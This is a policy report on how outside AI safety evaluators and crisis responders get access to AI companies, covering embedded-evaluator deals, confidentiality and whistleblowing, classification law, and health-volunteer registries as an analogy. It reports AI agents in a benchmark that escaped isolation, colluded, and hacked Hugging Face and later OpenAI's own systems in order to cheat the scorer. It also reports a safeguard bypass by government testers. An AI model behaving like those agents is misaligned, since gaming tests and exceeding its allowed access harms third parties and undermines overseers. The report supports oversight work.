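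Government testers also have to negotiate access. OpenAI describes its voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies can decline. Even an established relationship doesn't guarantee enough access. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the British institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test whether the final version was safe.

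### Programs for verified users

Some outsiders need a more capable version of a public product but don't need access to the company's internal systems. A security engineer who asks a public model to analyze malicious code may get a refusal, because an attacker could make the same request. In February 2026 OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a program to address this problem. Individuals can verify their identity online, companies can request access for their security teams, and OpenAI invites a smaller group to use more permissive models.

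The program is closer to a licence to buy a restricted product than to a clearance. An identity check of this kind can take minutes. The company learns who someone is and perhaps where they work, but little about their loyalties, so it still has to watch how they use the model. People can also rent out or lose control of verified accounts.

Verified status would still help in a crisis. If the researcher had it before Monday, she could spend the first day testing whether a released model had abilities like those of the stolen one. She would not see the company's logs, the unreleased model or any intelligence. A government could ask everyone on its list of experts to complete these checks beforehand at almost no cost, although each company would run its own checks.

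### The promise to embed evaluators

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through special interfaces shortly before release. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access." The pledges followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord later in September that commits them to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

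Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on AI risks, according to a TechCrunch report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

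OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Known limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
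| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | Reuters |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview | thezvi |
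| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models | thezvi |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | ITPro |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

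Critics said that OpenAI's version fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

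Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also reports that OpenAI often approves each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. A six-week contract, a list of approved colleagues and no access to Slack would be unusual terms for an employee. The pilots could still reveal serious problems, since METR will choose its own priorities within the training run and test the model's checkpoints itself.

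Payment raises questions about evaluators' independence at both companies. Anthropic pays its first announced embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts donations but no fees, although companies let it use their models for free.

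*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to these recommendations than OpenAI's pilots of a few weeks or months.

### Each company starts again

Federal agencies generally have to accept each other's clearance decisions, but no AI company has announced that it accepts another's vetting. The evaluator METR had to negotiate access to Anthropic and OpenAI separately. In November 2026, it could see nearly as much at Anthropic as an employee could, while OpenAI limited it to one training run.

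METR has tried to make itself easy to trust. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only a few of its own staff may see. An outside auditor examined its security controls for the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*. This type of audit assesses how the controls are designed on a single date, not whether they work over time. A company might accept the audit and still want to use its own contract and computers and have a say over who comes.

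The companies have several reasons to keep their checks separate. They compete with each other, and a company that relied on a rival's checks would bear the loss if those checks had missed someone. A company that regularly passed screening results to others could also become subject to the rules for credit-reporting firms. Comparing contracts is difficult too, because OpenAI's terms are confidential. A standard agreement that several companies signed in advance would remove some of the repetition, but it would have to settle who pays when a visitor leaks something.

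### How long company access takes

The best available measure of how quickly AI companies let outsiders in is the time from pledge to access. Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access 33 days after Amodei's promise, and OpenAI announced its agreements after 65. Both companies knew their evaluators well and had publicly promised to let them in. The companies and evaluators may have spent much of that time arguing over publication, since Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

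Access can come much faster when a company wants help with an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outside investigators work on its premises for two days, then invited them back, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. None of these figures separates background checks from legal negotiation. But they suggest that a willing company could admit the researcher in days, while no agency could grant a new Top Secret clearance that quickly.

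An unwilling company could keep her out much longer. American law gives independent experts no right to enter an AI company or read its files. Officials with legal powers can demand documents, but if the company contests the demand, getting them can take months.

The work itself also takes time. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by analyzing data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An expert who arrived on the first day of a crisis without knowing the company's systems would spend part of the week learning where the records were, a delay that the six METR employees already at Anthropic would avoid.

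### Non-disparagement and whistleblowing

Confidentiality agreements also bind a company's own staff, sometimes after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that promise. Those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

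Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's stock and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned stock, and it released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic admitted soon afterward that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It later wrote into its safety policy that no such clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

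Legislators responded with a narrower protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

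The act does not protect outside contractors or list independent evaluators as protected recipients. This matters because companies now invite evaluators to question their staff. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

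Nobody has published enough evidence to settle who is right. The case might still make the company's employees cautious about speaking, and Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI's terms for Apollo may make employees more cautious. As thezvi quotes them, Apollo can't publish what it learned in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when the company has refused.

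### How much secrecy costs safety work

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic began before the September pledges and was separate from the embedded team. According to KSL, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially harmful and help other developers go faster, which would increase the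 danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify.

His argument is strong for technical details that a rival could copy but weaker for the conclusions, which Anthropic let METR publish. METR could also say when a redaction had removed important evidence, which makes selective editing harder to hide. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take that judgment largely on trust. If Anthropic showed the withheld evidence to a second evaluator, or to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, readers would have two independent opinions and rivals still wouldn't see the technical details.

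In a crisis, warning officials quickly would matter more than publishing. OpenAI's September 2026 principles for assessors give the company time to fix problems before a report appears, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That delay is sensible for a software flaw that attackers could exploit, but officials may need to know on the day an evaluator finds evidence that a model is escaping control.

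Evaluators have only partial legal protection if they warn the government about a dangerous model. One of the contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 lets researchers disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but a voluntary warning to an agency would not clearly qualify. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and a dangerous model may not break any law.

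Companies could close this gap by adding a sentence to the contract that lets an evaluator contact named officials about an imminent danger without asking the company first. They would worry about false alarms and leaks from the agencies, but naming only a few officials and requiring them to keep the information confidential would address much of that concern. The evaluator's lawyers should ask for this clause before she signs, since she may have little time to negotiate afterward.

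## Whether AI safety work in a crisis would need classified access

Once the university researcher has signed a contract with the AI company, she can start reading the logs from the theft. The company wants to keep them private, but they are not classified. Whether a task in a crisis requires a clearance depends mostly on who owns the information involved. LawAI expects that responding to AI crises "will often require clearances". If most of the work required them, few outside experts could help in the first weeks, because the government takes months to clear a newcomer.

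### What the government may classify

An executive order that Obama signed in 2009 sets the rules for classification, and it was still in force in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. Under the order, information can be classified only if the government owns, controls or produced it, it concerns one of eight subjects, the damage from disclosing it can be described, and an official with authority to classify makes the decision.

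Advanced AI could easily meet the subject condition. The eight subjects include technological matters relating to national security, weaknesses in infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. A model that finds unknown flaws in power grid software would fit at least two.

The ownership condition is much harder to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the policy's aim as protecting "government-held information". The order defines "control" as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. An agency that borrows a company's model weights for testing therefore does not control them in this sense, and they are still the company's information.

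The government may classify the agency's test results because it produced them. A company could therefore be unable to read the government's conclusions about its own model.

Government contracts can also bring a company's work under the order. If the Defense Department pays a company to build a model, the department can classify what the company produces for it. A contractor or grantee who thinks new information should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. In a two-week crisis, the information could remain restricted throughout.

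Weights trained on secret reports might reveal their contents, so an agency would have good reason to classify the weights too. ISOO (2026) issued guidance in March on how agencies should handle classified information when they use AI.

The order also forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and from using secrecy to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. These limits should keep most alignment research unclassified, even when the government pays for it.

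### Nuclear weapons information

Restricted Data is the main exception to the ownership rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone creates it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that this applies to a government laboratory, a private company and an undergraduate who works out a design alone. Anyone who communicates the information intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so, can go to prison.

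The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it connected ideas that nobody had connected in public before, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. *Article VIII*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It on restricting AI research, points out that the government later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never had a chance to decide whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech.

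Language models also combine scattered public facts, so Zhang and Henderson think a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be Restricted Data. If anyone could extract such instructions from an openly released model, the weights themselves might be born secret. If a model stays on its developer's computers behind filters, perhaps only its answers would be.

This reading is plausible, but it relies heavily on a preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts. The ruling also concerned an article that someone wrote deliberately, while a developer may not know what its model can produce. Even so, an evaluator has reason to be careful, because pushing a model to design a weapon might create information that she has no right to possess. She would also need someone who knew real weapon designs to check the model's answer.

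Biology has no rule that classifies research results just because of their subject. An evaluator can use published science to test whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, and she would need a clearance only to use the government's secret assessments.

### Secrecy orders and export controls

The government can also restrict some inventions it does not own. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security. The office withholds the patent while the order is in force. An order lasts a year, and the office may renew it, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*.

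In fiscal year 2017, 39 new orders under the Invention Secrecy Act applied to private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). Use of the law has grown since then. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* table shows 356 new orders in fiscal year 2024, up from 125 a year earlier, and 6,471 in effect at the end of the year. Only 94 of the new orders were in the Defense Department's "classified" category, and another 145 concerned export-controlled technology.

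These orders could cover an AI company's patent application for a new training method, but they would rarely cover its most valuable secrets. Companies keep model weights private instead of patenting them, and the patent office cannot impose an order unless a company files an application.

Export controls are a much more practical way to restrict a private model than classifying it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required export licenses for two of Anthropic's models. The executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed that month creates no licensing system, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini considers any model that the government designates under the order for its cyber abilities a strong candidate for export controls.

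Export controls depend on nationality and immigration status, not on clearances. If the stolen model were export-controlled, the company could still give the researcher access because she is a US citizen. Her Indian colleague might need a license to see the model's technical details. He would not need one if he had a green card, because permanent residents ordinarily count as US persons under these rules, although they can't hold a clearance.

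Under current law, a private company's weights and research are usually trade secrets, and export controls may restrict who can see them. They become classified only in unusual circumstances, such as when the company produced them for the government or they contain nuclear weapons information.

### Which crisis tasks need a clearance

Sorting the main tasks by who holds the necessary information gives this result:

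| Task | Who holds the information | Is a clearance necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | The company | No |
| Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | The company | Only to use the government's classified tests |
| Incident forensics | The company and the victims | Only if the incident reached classified systems |
| Securing weights | The company | Only to read classified threat reports |
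| Tests with nuclear weapons knowledge | The Energy Department | Yes, normally a Q clearance |
| Tests with biological weapons knowledge | Scientists, the company and some agencies | Only to use classified assessments |
| Work on government networks | The agency that runs the network | Yes on classified networks; ordinary vetting on others |
| Attribution to a foreign state | The company and intelligence agencies | Yes for the intelligence, often with SCI approval |

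LawAI's claim is right about crises as a whole but could mislead a planner who applied it to individual responders. Nearly every serious crisis would include some classified work, because officials would want to know whether a foreign government was involved, but most responders could still be doing unclassified work. In LawAI's example of an AI agent that escapes its limits and spreads across networks, engineers would spend much of their time examining private computers and shutting down copies of the agent. The clearest exception is a failure inside a military system, where almost everything worth examining would be classified.

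The researcher in the opening example could do most of her job without a clearance. She could test the stolen model's abilities on the company's own copy and estimate what equipment the thieves would need to run it. Someone with a clearance would have to read the intelligence on who had it.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 supports this division of work. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could cheat.

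According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21. Until then, an investigator might reasonably have suspected a foreign government and asked to see classified intelligence, but the decisive evidence was in OpenAI's own records.

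OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behavior. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, nine days after the company discovered it was responsible, and began work on its premises that evening.

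The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information. The investigators could still describe the general terms of the arrangement and state whether OpenAI had redacted anything important to their conclusions. They reported that it had not, except where noted. As usual, METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

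The investigators waited longer for complete data than for access to the building. They began their first visit, which ended on July 31, with about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more and then, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The investigators warned in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions from what they had.

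The investigators returned on August 5 and 6 and found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30 percent. It supplied many more transcripts for a third visit on August 15 and 16, bringing the total to about 1,300 and the coverage to just over 90 percent. The investigators therefore had nearly complete records 17 days after the agreement, and they published their findings 11 days later.

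The investigators also needed computing power, since many transcripts were millions of words long. OpenAI raised their usage limit for its GPT-5.6 Sol model tenfold over the three visits and gave them a version without the filters that block hacking-related requests. The investigators warned that the AI agents they used for the analysis had made errors, some of which took a long time to notice.

The investigators were never able to run the internal model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset. OpenAI did let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a thorough investigation would also require running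 every model involved and searching the training data.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that the team behind *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was far too small and its questions far too narrow. The criticism of the scope is fair, because the agreement excluded both how the behavior arose in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which may have been the more alarming event.

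The investigators' account of their terms and timetable mentions no security clearance. By law, their work would not be expected to require one, because the records belonged to a private company and described attacks on private computers. A clearance also would not have given them access to the internal model or let them investigate more questions, since OpenAI controlled both. It would have mattered if the agents had entered a classified network, or if the evidence had pointed to a foreign intelligence service instead of OpenAI.

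### How classified access could spread

One successful investigation doesn't prove that future ones would stay unclassified. Officials did not run this one, but they may want to run the next if the damage is worse. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that laboratories working toward advanced general intelligence have more in common with private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories than with drug companies. It argues that the government should therefore keep spies out, and that rules mainly requiring companies to disclose their safety practices are inadequate. A government that accepted the comparison would probably want to vet far more people.

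The partnerships that the national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered could also bring classified threat intelligence into private companies. Suppose an intelligence officer tells a cleared security chief at an AI company that a foreign group has recruited someone in the company's data center. The chief can't tell the engineers who would have to change the locks unless they are also cleared or the officer agrees to an unclassified version.

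If two people on a ten-person team lack clearances, they must leave the room whenever someone discusses a Secret report, or the others must avoid the subject. Managers under pressure will be tempted to pick only people who can attend everything. Every member would then need clearance for the team's most secret document, even if only two of them used it.

Classification also carries over into new documents. Under the 2009 order, anyone who summarizes classified material must mark the summary accordingly, so an engineer who copies a Secret sentence from a report into her analysis of company logs has created a partly Secret document. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the usual standards for classification. Information stays classified even if it leaks, so if a secret government assessment of the model appeared online,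 cleared officials still could not freely discuss it with outsiders who had read it.

### Splitting, summarizing and downgrading

Officials can limit this spread. The same order requires them to mark which parts of a document are classified. If only a small part is, they must, whenever practicable, put it in a separate addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. They can also declassify information that no longer needs protection, or lower the level of information that needs less.

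Suppose an intercepted telephone call reveals that a group is renting computers from a particular company to run the stolen model. The researcher needs to know only what computers the group has, so that she can say whether the model will run on them and how fast. An official could tell her this in one unclassified sentence without mentioning the call, if the detail did not itself expose the source.

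This method depends on someone knowing which details matter. An official might remove the time of the download as irrelevant, when a machine-learning specialist would have seen that it showed which version the thieves had taken. The government therefore needs some cleared AI specialists to read the originals and write the summaries. A few of them could keep many uncleared colleagues informed.

Joint evaluations offer some evidence about how well AI safety work can proceed without classified access. Beginning in 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the agency had drawn up a list of warning signs in a form it could share with the company's engineers. Without needing the weapon designs, the engineers used the list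 to build a filter that separated worrying questions from harmless ones with about 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

That is a good example of separating secret work from open work, but the partnership had been running for more than a year when Anthropic announced the filter. In a crisis, officials would have to decide within hours what they could safely share, and they would probably be more cautious. A list prepared beforehand would help considerably.

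Other evaluations seem to have needed no classified information. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day, and its account of the work mentions no classified material. Later that year METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard nondisclosure agreement. The main condition was that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approve the published text.

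The government's 2026 plans further support the argument that classification will spread. The June executive order calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Security Agency is one of the bodies responsible for developing it. Staff who design or run these tests will need clearances. Company engineers without clearances may learn that their model crossed a threshold but not which task it completed, which would make the danger harder to fix.

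Participation is officially voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists how trade secrets and weights would be handled, and who would receive them, among the matters still to be settled. Nothing in the order's basic design prevents the agencies from keeping the tests classified while giving the company the results in a usable form.

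Classified tests would also miss some of the most important models. The America First Policy Institute points out that companies use their most capable systems internally without disclosing them, and calls this a loophole in government testing. The main OpenAI model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. When a model like that misbehaves, the company's staff and any evaluators working with them will probably be the only people who can study it immediately.

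The evidence so far weighs against general clearance for AI safety work. Governments and companies have kept secret material away from most of this work, though mostly outside emergencies. The exceptions are tasks that require examining the secret itself, such as a weapon design or a military network.

### Company-led, government-supervised and government-run development

The number of experts who would need clearances depends most on who controls the development of advanced AI. Suppose 20 outside experts respond to the theft of the weights. If companies lead development, as they do now, perhaps four of the 20 would need clearances. Two might help intelligence agencies work out who has the weights, one might advise the company's security team on secret threat reports, and one might write unclassified summaries for the others. These numbers are guesses, but they fit the table of tasks.

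Under government supervision, companies would still own their models, but agencies would test them, set security rules and regularly share intelligence. The voluntary framework of June 2026 is a step in this direction. Eight of the team's 20 members might need clearances instead of four, with the extra people running classified tests or checking the company's defenses. The other 12 could work on company material. The number of cleared members would depend on agencies' habits as much as on law, because a cautious agency could classify its test results by default and leave the company unsure what they showed.

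In a government-run project, the ownership condition would no longer protect much from classification. A model that federal staff or contractors built for the government would be government information, and officials could classify its weights, training methods and test results if they met the order's other conditions. Nearly all 20 experts might need clearances, including those doing alignment research on the model. The citizenship rule would then exclude many of the best candidates, including the researcher's Indian colleague.

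A government-controlled project would not have to be entirely secret. The order allows classification but does not require it, and the National Laboratories already do a great deal of unclassified research alongside their weapons work. A project could keep its most capable model secret while letting uncleared researchers study smaller models with similar flaws. Those researchers might miss problems that appear only in the largest model, so the project would still need alignment researchers with full access.

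A government takeover in the middle of a crisis would be the hardest case. Engineers who had worked on a model for years would suddenly need clearances to see new information about it, and some could not get them. Officials could give citizens interim clearances, much as the Army used provisional arrangements for scientists who already knew about the atomic bomb. For noncitizens, they would have to leave parts of the project unclassified or lose people who understood the model best.

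## Registries of pre-checked health volunteers

Hospitals face a similar staffing problem in disasters, when they may need more doctors and nurses by the next morning, including people who have never worked there. The United States prepares for this with credentialing registries, which list volunteers whose identity, licenses and skills officials check before an emergency. The national program is the Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals, or ESAR-VHP. After more than 20 years, there is some evidence of what checking people in advance can achieve.

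### The September 2001 volunteers and the 2002 law

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many doctors, nurses and paramedics went to lower Manhattan to help. Officials could not easily tell who was qualified, so they could not safely use many volunteers who probably were. The attacks left fewer injured survivors than hospitals had prepared for, so the confusion may have led to few deaths, but it could have led to many more in a disaster with thousands of wounded.

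*Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals* explains that hospitals may be unable to confirm a volunteer's license, training or employment during a disaster, partly because telephone and computer links may fail. It comes from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the emergency-response arm of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

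Congress created ESAR-VHP in a 2002 law on bioterrorism and public health emergencies. The program is a set of separate registries that states and territories run with guidance from ASPR, according to ASPR's *About ESAR-VHP*. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency system for advance registration of volunteer health professional*, the program gives the Department of Health and Human Services no power over how states issue licenses or how hospitals choose their staff.

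In 2006 Congress ordered the department to link the state systems into one national network within a year. Fourteen years later, officials said the systems were still not connected, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020). ASPR nevertheless considered them interoperable because they use the same data definitions. A state short of nurses would have to ask other states to search their own lists.

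### How a state checks and calls volunteers

A nurse registers online with her state and gives her contact details, license number and place of work. State staff confirm the license with the licensing board and ask her hospital whether she works there. They must also check that she is not on a federal list of people excluded from government health programs for reasons such as fraud or patient abuse. The state then assigns her to one of four levels. HHS's *Interim Technical and Policy Guidelines, Standards, and Definitions* (2010) set these rules for 20 professions, from physicians to veterinarians.

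| Level | What the state must confirm | Who confirms it | Where the volunteer could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current work in a hospital and an unrestricted license | The hospital and the licensing board | Hospitals |
| 2 | Current work in another setting and an unrestricted license | The employer, or a colleague if the person is in private practice, and the licensing board | Clinics, nursing homes, shelters |
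| 3 | A license, certification or other legal qualification to practice | The licensing board or certifying body | Work that the qualification permits |
| 4 | Health care education or experience | The school or employer | Assisting clinicians and giving basic care |

Retired doctors without a license and medical students usually fall into Level 4. If the state can't confirm enough for any level, it can't accept the applicant. The credentials that determine the level don't cover criminal history, foreign ties or the ability to keep a secret.

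The system is fast largely because it relies on checks that others have already made. HHS stopped requiring states to confirm volunteers' degrees for the top three levels because a licensing board would already have required one. Hospital representatives told the department that, after a license, they most wanted to know whether another hospital employed the volunteer or had given her privileges (permission to treat patients there).

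When an emergency agency asks for help, the state has two hours to search its registry and produce a list of people to contact. It must name those who are willing within 12 hours and supply a verified list of those available within 24 hours. States must also recheck credentials every six months and test their systems in drills. They record each volunteer's other commitments, such as membership in a federal disaster team, so that two agencies don't unknowingly count on the same person.

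The 24-hour limit applies to the list, not to the nurse's arrival. According to ASPR's *Information for Health Organizations and Employers*, registration does not oblige anyone to serve, so she can also refuse.

### What a registry does not supply

Being on a registry does not by itself let a nurse treat patients in another state, insure her against lawsuits or protect her job. Other laws and organizations fill some of these gaps.

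| What the volunteer still needs | Who or what may supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to practice in another state | The interstate compact, the uniform volunteer practitioners act or a governor's order | Coverage varies by state and employer |
| Protection from lawsuits | Federal and state liability laws, or the hospital's insurance | The federal rule is short-lived |
| Hospital privileges | Each hospital's emergency procedure | Hospitals apply different procedures |
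| Pay | The state, the hospital or a temporary federal appointment | Many volunteers receive none |
| Job protection | A temporary federal appointment, some state laws or the employer's goodwill | Registration alone gives none |

Every state belongs to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress ratified in 1996. Under the compact, a state whose governor has declared a disaster can request staff from other members, recognize their licenses and reimburse the states that sent them (Iserson, 2020, *Augmenting the Disaster Healthcare Workforce*). But GAO points out that the compact covers only state personnel, and most nurses work for private employers. Some states solve this by making volunteers temporary state employees or agents. In April 2020, 12 states and the District of Columbia still lacked sufficient authority to send private volunteers across state lines.

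States that adopt the Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act, a model law, recognize other states' licenses during a declared emergency. According to Iserson, 18 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by 2020. Depending on the state, volunteers get either clear immunity from lawsuits or a more general form of liability protection, according to Streamline Verify's *COVID-19 Toolkit*.

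States without the act could still move quickly. GAO reports that the health secretary urged states in March 2020 to let outside professionals practice, and that 44 states had taken some action on licensing by April 16. Governments could therefore largely solve the problem of permission to practice during the emergency, though advance agreements would have saved weeks.

Congress dealt with part of the liability problem in 2019. Under the U.S. Code's *Health care professionals assisting during a public health emergency*, a registered volunteer who crosses a state line is subject only to the liability law of the state where she works, as if she lived there. This does not make her immune. In a public health emergency, the rule applies for at most the first 90 days, excluding renewals. The COVID-19 emergency began in January 2020, so those 90 days ended months before the first vaccination clinics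 opened. A similar rule for presidential emergency declarations covers only their "initial period".

Hospitals can give a doctor emergency privileges after seeing a license, photo identification and, usually, details of malpractice insurance. Iserson notes that the hospital's bylaws must already allow this. Hospitals that have not prepared can delay a volunteer whom the state has already checked. *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Prototype Regional Disaster Teleconsultation System* (2025) describes a test in which specialists remotely advised clinicians in other states. Emergency waivers made this legal, but differences in hospital credentialing and worries about liability still delayed it.

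The Medical Reserve Corps does more than list volunteers. Its local units, usually sponsored by a health department or similar body, train them and use them at flu clinics and health fairs between emergencies. Under the U.S. Code, the federal government may appoint members as temporary personnel during a public health emergency, and state law governs them in other cases. Members of federal disaster medical teams serve under similar appointments and, like military reservists, have the right to return to their civilian jobs. Other volunteers may have to rely on their employers' goodwill. ASPR urges employers to let staff volunteer and acknowledges that many volunteers feel guilty about leaving colleagues with extra work.

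### Katrina, Haiti and COVID-19

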